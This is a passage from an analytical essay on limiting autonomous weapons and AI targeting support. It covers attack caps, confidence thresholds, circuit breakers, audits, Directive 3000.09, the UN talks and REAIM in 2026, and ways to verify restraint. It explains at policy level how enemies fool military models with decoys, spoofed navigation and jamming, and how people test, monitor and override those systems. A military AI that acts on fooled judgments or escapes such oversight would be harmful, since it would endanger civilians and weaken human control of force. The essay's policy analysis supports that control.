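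American policy already includes a limit of this kind. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or ask an operator. An enemy can defeat an area limit by sending a drone false satellite-navigation signals that give it the wrong position. A target list fails when it is out of date, as probably happened at the school in Minab.

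A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a fault that repeats. If a missile battery's software misidentifies friendly aircraft and six of them fly home together, a cap of two engagements saves at least four. But if eight real missiles arrive, the same cap prevents the battery from engaging six of them unless the crew renews it in time. Caps therefore suit weapons that search for targets better than they suit guns that protect a ship.

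The cap also has to cover the whole force, since 200 drones with two shots each can make 400 attacks. *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), on a US Army blog, predicts that commanders will deal less with single decisions and more with systems that run many decision cycles at almost the same time. It is hard to keep a shared count of attacks across those systems when jamming cuts their links. A commander can avoid the need for one by giving each drone a fixed share of the cap beforehand, although some drones will then run out while others have shots to spare.

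A cap lets one side contain an automated exchange without the other's agreement. In the earlier model, each reply was 1.2 times the size of the act before it. If side A never replies with more than five drones, side B replies with six, and the exchange stays at that level. At two seconds a reply, though, A would still use 75 drones a minute. If A also has a total limit of 40, its attacks end in about half a minute, and B's end too if B's machines only answer attacks. If B is mounting a real offensive, the limit makes A's drones stop attacking mid-battle.

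### When the model is sure and wrong

A short calculation supports White's advice to demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis. Suppose engineers test a model on aircraft of which half are hostile, and find that 99 per cent of those scoring 0.99 really are hostile. In a tense period short of war, perhaps one aircraft in a hundred near the ship is hostile. Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with what was likely beforehand, gives

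odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

In the test, a score of 0.99 raised the odds of hostility from 1 to 1 to 99 to 1, a factor of 99. In the crisis the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same score raises them only to 1 to 1, and an aircraft that scores 0.99 is as likely to be harmless as hostile. To be 99 per cent sure that an aircraft is hostile, the commander would have to require a score of about 0.9999.

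The higher threshold slows the response, because the system has to wait for better evidence, and some real attacks will get through. Someone also has to lower the threshold when the crisis turns into open war, and may do so too late.

Raising the threshold does much less to prevent errors that the model makes with confidence. In this invented example, a model labels 100 objects as rocket launchers. Eighty are launchers, ten are lorries seen in poor light, and ten are decoys the enemy built to look like launchers.

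| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Real launchers attacked | 80 | 50 |
| Lorries attacked | 10 | 0 |
| Decoys attacked | 10 | 10 |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | 20% | 17% |

The stricter threshold excludes the lorries, which had doubtful scores, but not the decoys, which score above 0.99 because they have every feature that the model associates with a launcher. Only 50 of the 60 objects that scored at least 0.99, or 83 per cent, are launchers. The commander has given up 30 real launchers to reduce the share of wrong attacks by about three percentage points. Raising the threshold to 0.999 might remove more launchers than decoys, since a good decoy can look more typical than a real launcher.

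A reader's reply to White's article argues that a model's confidence score reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people chose months or years before the weapon reached the war. The score doesn't show whether the enemy has since changed its methods. The remedy is to check the target against evidence the model did not use. A wooden decoy launcher may look real on camera but give off no engine heat, so a rule that requires the camera and a heat sensor to agree would reject it. The extra check takes longer, and it fails if the enemy puts a stove in the decoy.

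The same reader would add short pauses for a person to ask whether the label is a fact or a probability, and which single indicator would most change the assessment. The pauses would vary with the level of command and the consequences. They are practical for a headquarters choosing tomorrow's targets, but not for a crew with 17 seconds.

### Defaults and pauses

White's defaults for uncertain cases (a defensive move, a non-physical measure or silent standby) can stop a glitch from becoming a strike, but they sometimes mean taking the first hit. Their main weakness is that an enemy can create uncertainty on purpose. If heavy jamming puts a swarm into standby, the enemy will jam it just before attacking. Non-physical measures can also be misread. Jamming a rival's radar harms nobody directly, but air forces also jam radars to clear the way for bombers, so the rival may think a raid is starting.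 Moving away or switching on close-range defences is less ambiguous.

A circuit breaker is needed when the machine is already acting. White's version alerts commanders to possible deception, which helps only if they have time to respond. In an exchange with two-second replies, the breaker has to stop the attacks by itself. It could do so when, for instance, the system fires faster than planned or its sensors disagree. A sensitive breaker will sometimes halt a justified defence, and an enemy that learns the trigger can set it off with cheap balloons.

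Unlike the exchange that halted trading in 2010, a navy can pause only its own weapons. Whether a one-sided pause makes sense depends on how the other side's machines work. Suppose A expects to lose 20 drones in the next half-minute if it fights on. If it switches everything off, it loses two should B's machines only answer attacks, because B then stops as well. It loses 30 should B press on. With *r* as the probability that B stops, pausing costs A fewer drones when

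2r + 30(1 − r) < 20

This is true when *r* is above about 36 per cent, so A needs some reason to expect a matching pause, but not a guarantee. A needs less trust for a narrower pause, in which it halts only its attacks and keeps shooting down whatever approaches. It might then lose 22 drones instead of 30 if B does not pause, and *r* would have to exceed only 10 per cent.

An agreement made in peacetime could raise *r* further. Two governments might agree, for example, that if either side loses ten uncrewed aircraft within a minute, both will halt attacks in that area for five minutes. Each side can count its own losses but can't be sure of the other's count. The winning side will also be tempted to stop a few seconds late. When each reply takes two seconds, few governments would mistake a ten-second delay for an accident, so the victim of a breach would at least know that someone on the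 other side had chosen to go on, or had not prepared its machines to stop.

### Tests, audits and training

Red-teaming means appointing people to attack your own system as an enemy would. White wants specialised teams to probe and spoof military AI, and Raska wants governance frameworks to require both adversarial testing and validation of data before a model uses it. Testing delays a system's deployment by weeks or months but does not lengthen its decision cycle.

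The limits of testing are partly statistical. If a team tries one kind of decoy 300 times in independent trials and it never works, they can be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. But they have learned nothing about decoys they did not think of, and an enemy will look for those. A software update can also make the old results worthless, so testing has to continue after the system enters service.

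The Pentagon's record here is mixed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, continuous monitoring is how an armed force would find out that an enemy had learned to fool its software.

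White also proposes randomised "cognitive audits", in which staff have to reconstruct by hand the data and logic behind a machine's plan. If a headquarters receives 200 plans a day and each reconstruction takes three hours, auditing one plan in 50 takes 12 staff hours a day and does not delay the other plans. Four audits a day will miss most bad plans, but their main value is in keeping officers able to plan without the machine.

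For an audit to be useful, the staff need the original photographs and reports, not just the software's own database. Audits also work better for a tool that matches weapons to targets by known rules than for a neural network, because officers can check a network's inputs but may only be able to make a plausible guess about how it produced its output.

The remedy also requires people who know what to look for. Raska recommends that military education teach future commanders to question a model's outputs and manage escalation under time pressure. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels similarly says that ordinary service members need to recognise when handing a decision to a machine is inappropriate. Training does not slow the decision cycle, but the nine-country experiment on aircraft identification suggests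 that a short introduction on its own could do harm.

Raska recommends assigning human responsibility for every phase of the loop and ensuring that commanders can examine and override the software's recommendations. In practice, one named officer could be responsible for the sensor data, another for the model's version, and a third for the threshold. After a wrongful strike, investigators would then not have to start with the person who took the final action. The arrangement fails if those officers have no power to delay the system's use.

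### Which rules exist in December 2026

Raska argues that it is no longer enough to regulate autonomous weapons or to set thresholds for keeping a human in the loop. He wants international norms to cover the software used for command, intelligence and surveillance, including how transparent it is, how it affects escalation and how compliance can be verified. Existing rules mostly do not go that far.

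The law of war already applies to any attack, whatever software helped to prepare it. The instruments below add to that law, or may do so later.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who stands outside? | Does it reach decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Defense Department, which can change it | All other states, and US agencies outside the department | No, if they are not weapon systems |
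| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not yet; the text and its legal status are still open | States outside the convention, such as Iran and North Korea | Not as such; the mandate is for autonomous weapons |
| General Assembly resolutions | No | Opponents can ignore them | One on military AI does; those on autonomous weapons do not |
| REAIM declarations and GC REAIM's report | No | The United States and China did not join the 2026 declaration | Yes |
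| US–China AI incident channel | It sets no limits on weapons or software | All other states | Unclear |

#### Directive 3000.09

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems.

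Officials who wrote the 2023 version of the directive explain in War on the Rocks that, contrary to common belief, it bans no autonomous weapons and does not require a human in the loop for each use of force. "Appropriate" human judgment can therefore mean a decision made well in advance. The Department of Defense also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system from the directive. A program that proposes a thousand targets for people to approve falls outside it, even if they approve every one.

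In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in July, when Tan (2026) discussed the dispute over its terms in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the January 2023 text remains the last confirmed public version.

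The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that AI systems are controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. According to Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command instead of outside regulators. That may work well when a commander has misused a tool, but less well if the chain of command itself wants more targets than reviewers can check.

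CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by treating targeting software as a weapon system. A map program such as Maven could then need the same kind of review as an autonomous drone. Officials would also have to decide where targeting begins. Even software that only sorts photographs influences who ends up on a target list, but reviewing every such tool would slow work that poses little danger.

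American doctrine is moving towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on unpublished targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The principles describe an expected move from people initiating actions to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and include the possibility that future warfare will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing present practice, so the reply doesn't contradict the principles, which concern a possible future.

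Congress may put some limits into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence bill under discussion in June 2026 would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons. It would also bar the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. The planning clause would cover decision-support systems, but the bill does not explain what appropriate judgement would involve.

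The Cove contrasts the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and with NATO's principles, which call for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility. NATO's principles cover the use of AI in defence generally, so they apply to decision support, but they leave each ally to decide how long a review should take.

#### The United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports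 that, before the latest conference, a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide its legal nature.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early in the morning of 21 November after all-night negotiations. Brazil and six other states had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several meetings that week had already been cancelled because of Russian objections about procedure. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones to fight Russia, was among the states that backed a protocol or were open to one, according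 to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The conference did make progress by moving from discussing elements to drafting an instrument, but the states that opposed binding rules in November could oppose them again in 2028.

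The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions are not binding. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in its disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. A separate resolution of December 2024, on AI in the military domain generally, is broad enough to include decision support. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined the mine ban.

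#### REAIM and the US–China channel

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI as a whole, which makes them the closest international process to Raska's proposal. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit produced a political declaration that was not legally binding. About 60 states endorsed the one in Seoul, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, only 35 of some 85 participating governments signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The process has lost the support of the United States, which has the most advanced fielded systems, while its subject has become more urgent.

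GC REAIM, the expert commission that grew out of the first summit, published its report *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The commission wants governments to build responsibility into military AI from the start. The report is advisory, and Raska's note for the commission gives his own view.

The United States announced an AI incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel lets officials explain an accident and ask the other side to hold back. It is far too slow for an exchange with two-second replies, but it could help in the hours after a clash between drones, when leaders are deciding whether to retaliate. It also gives the two governments a place to agree on matching pauses in advance. It is unclear whether the channel covers military systems.

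### Can anyone verify restraint?

Sceptics of any treaty point out that inspectors would find it much harder to check a software setting than to count missiles. A government also has good reason to keep inspectors away from its targeting code, because a rival that has studied the code will know how to deceive the system.

Watching a weapon's behaviour can rule out human approval of a shot but cannot confirm it. If a ship fires at a surprise threat within a tenth of a second, nobody can have approved the shot, because people take about half a second to make even a simple choice. But a ten-second delay does not prove that a person decided, since a programmer can make the software wait.

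#### Logs

One reply is to record what each weapon does and let inspectors check the record after an incident. In a version that Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013, the armed force would store the sensor data, the software version and any human commands for every attack, and keep them secret. It would also calculate a hash of each record, a short string of characters that would come out different if anyone altered the record, and deposit it with an international body. If another state later complained, the force would open the record of that attack, and inspectors would recalculate the hash and check that it matched the deposited one.

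This protects most secrets with almost no loss of speed. It can show that a record is unchanged, but not that the record was true when the force made it. A state could log a human approval that never took place, or fly some drones without logging them. An enemy may also destroy a drone along with its records. Logs are most useful to a government that has behaved well and wants to prove that an attack was an accident, but they don't prevent the attack.

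#### Shared incident rules

Another response is to regulate conduct that both sides can see. The model is the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised, among other things, that their ships and aircraft would not simulate attacks on each other. Their navies could watch for violations without inspecting any equipment. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Such an agreement might require drones to stay several kilometres from crewed ships, or a state to give notice when a drone malfunctions.

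Such rules reduce the number of ambiguous encounters, whatever software the drones run. They also limit a navy's freedom of movement, which it will miss most in waters it claims. A state preparing a surprise attack can obey the rules until it attacks.

#### Limits on what a rival can see

Governments can also limit deployments, which satellites and radars can partly check. The simplest limit is distance. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second needs 30 minutes to cover 90 kilometres, so keeping two swarms that far apart would give governments the half-hour they needed to arrange a halt in the earlier model. For missiles that fly at 2 kilometres a second, the same half-hour would require a separation of 3,600 kilometres. Limits on distance therefore suit slow drones much better than fast missiles. Limits on numbers suit ships and large launchers better than small drones, which an army can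 hide in lorries.

Decision-support systems are harder to verify than weapons because they run on ordinary computers inside a headquarters, where outsiders cannot see them deployed. The pace of strikes is also a poor guide to how staff use them. The realistic inspectors are a country's own legislators, auditors and military oversight staff. Military Times reports that by February 2026 the Pentagon had filled three of the ten posts it had authorised for overseeing responsible AI, and officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest.
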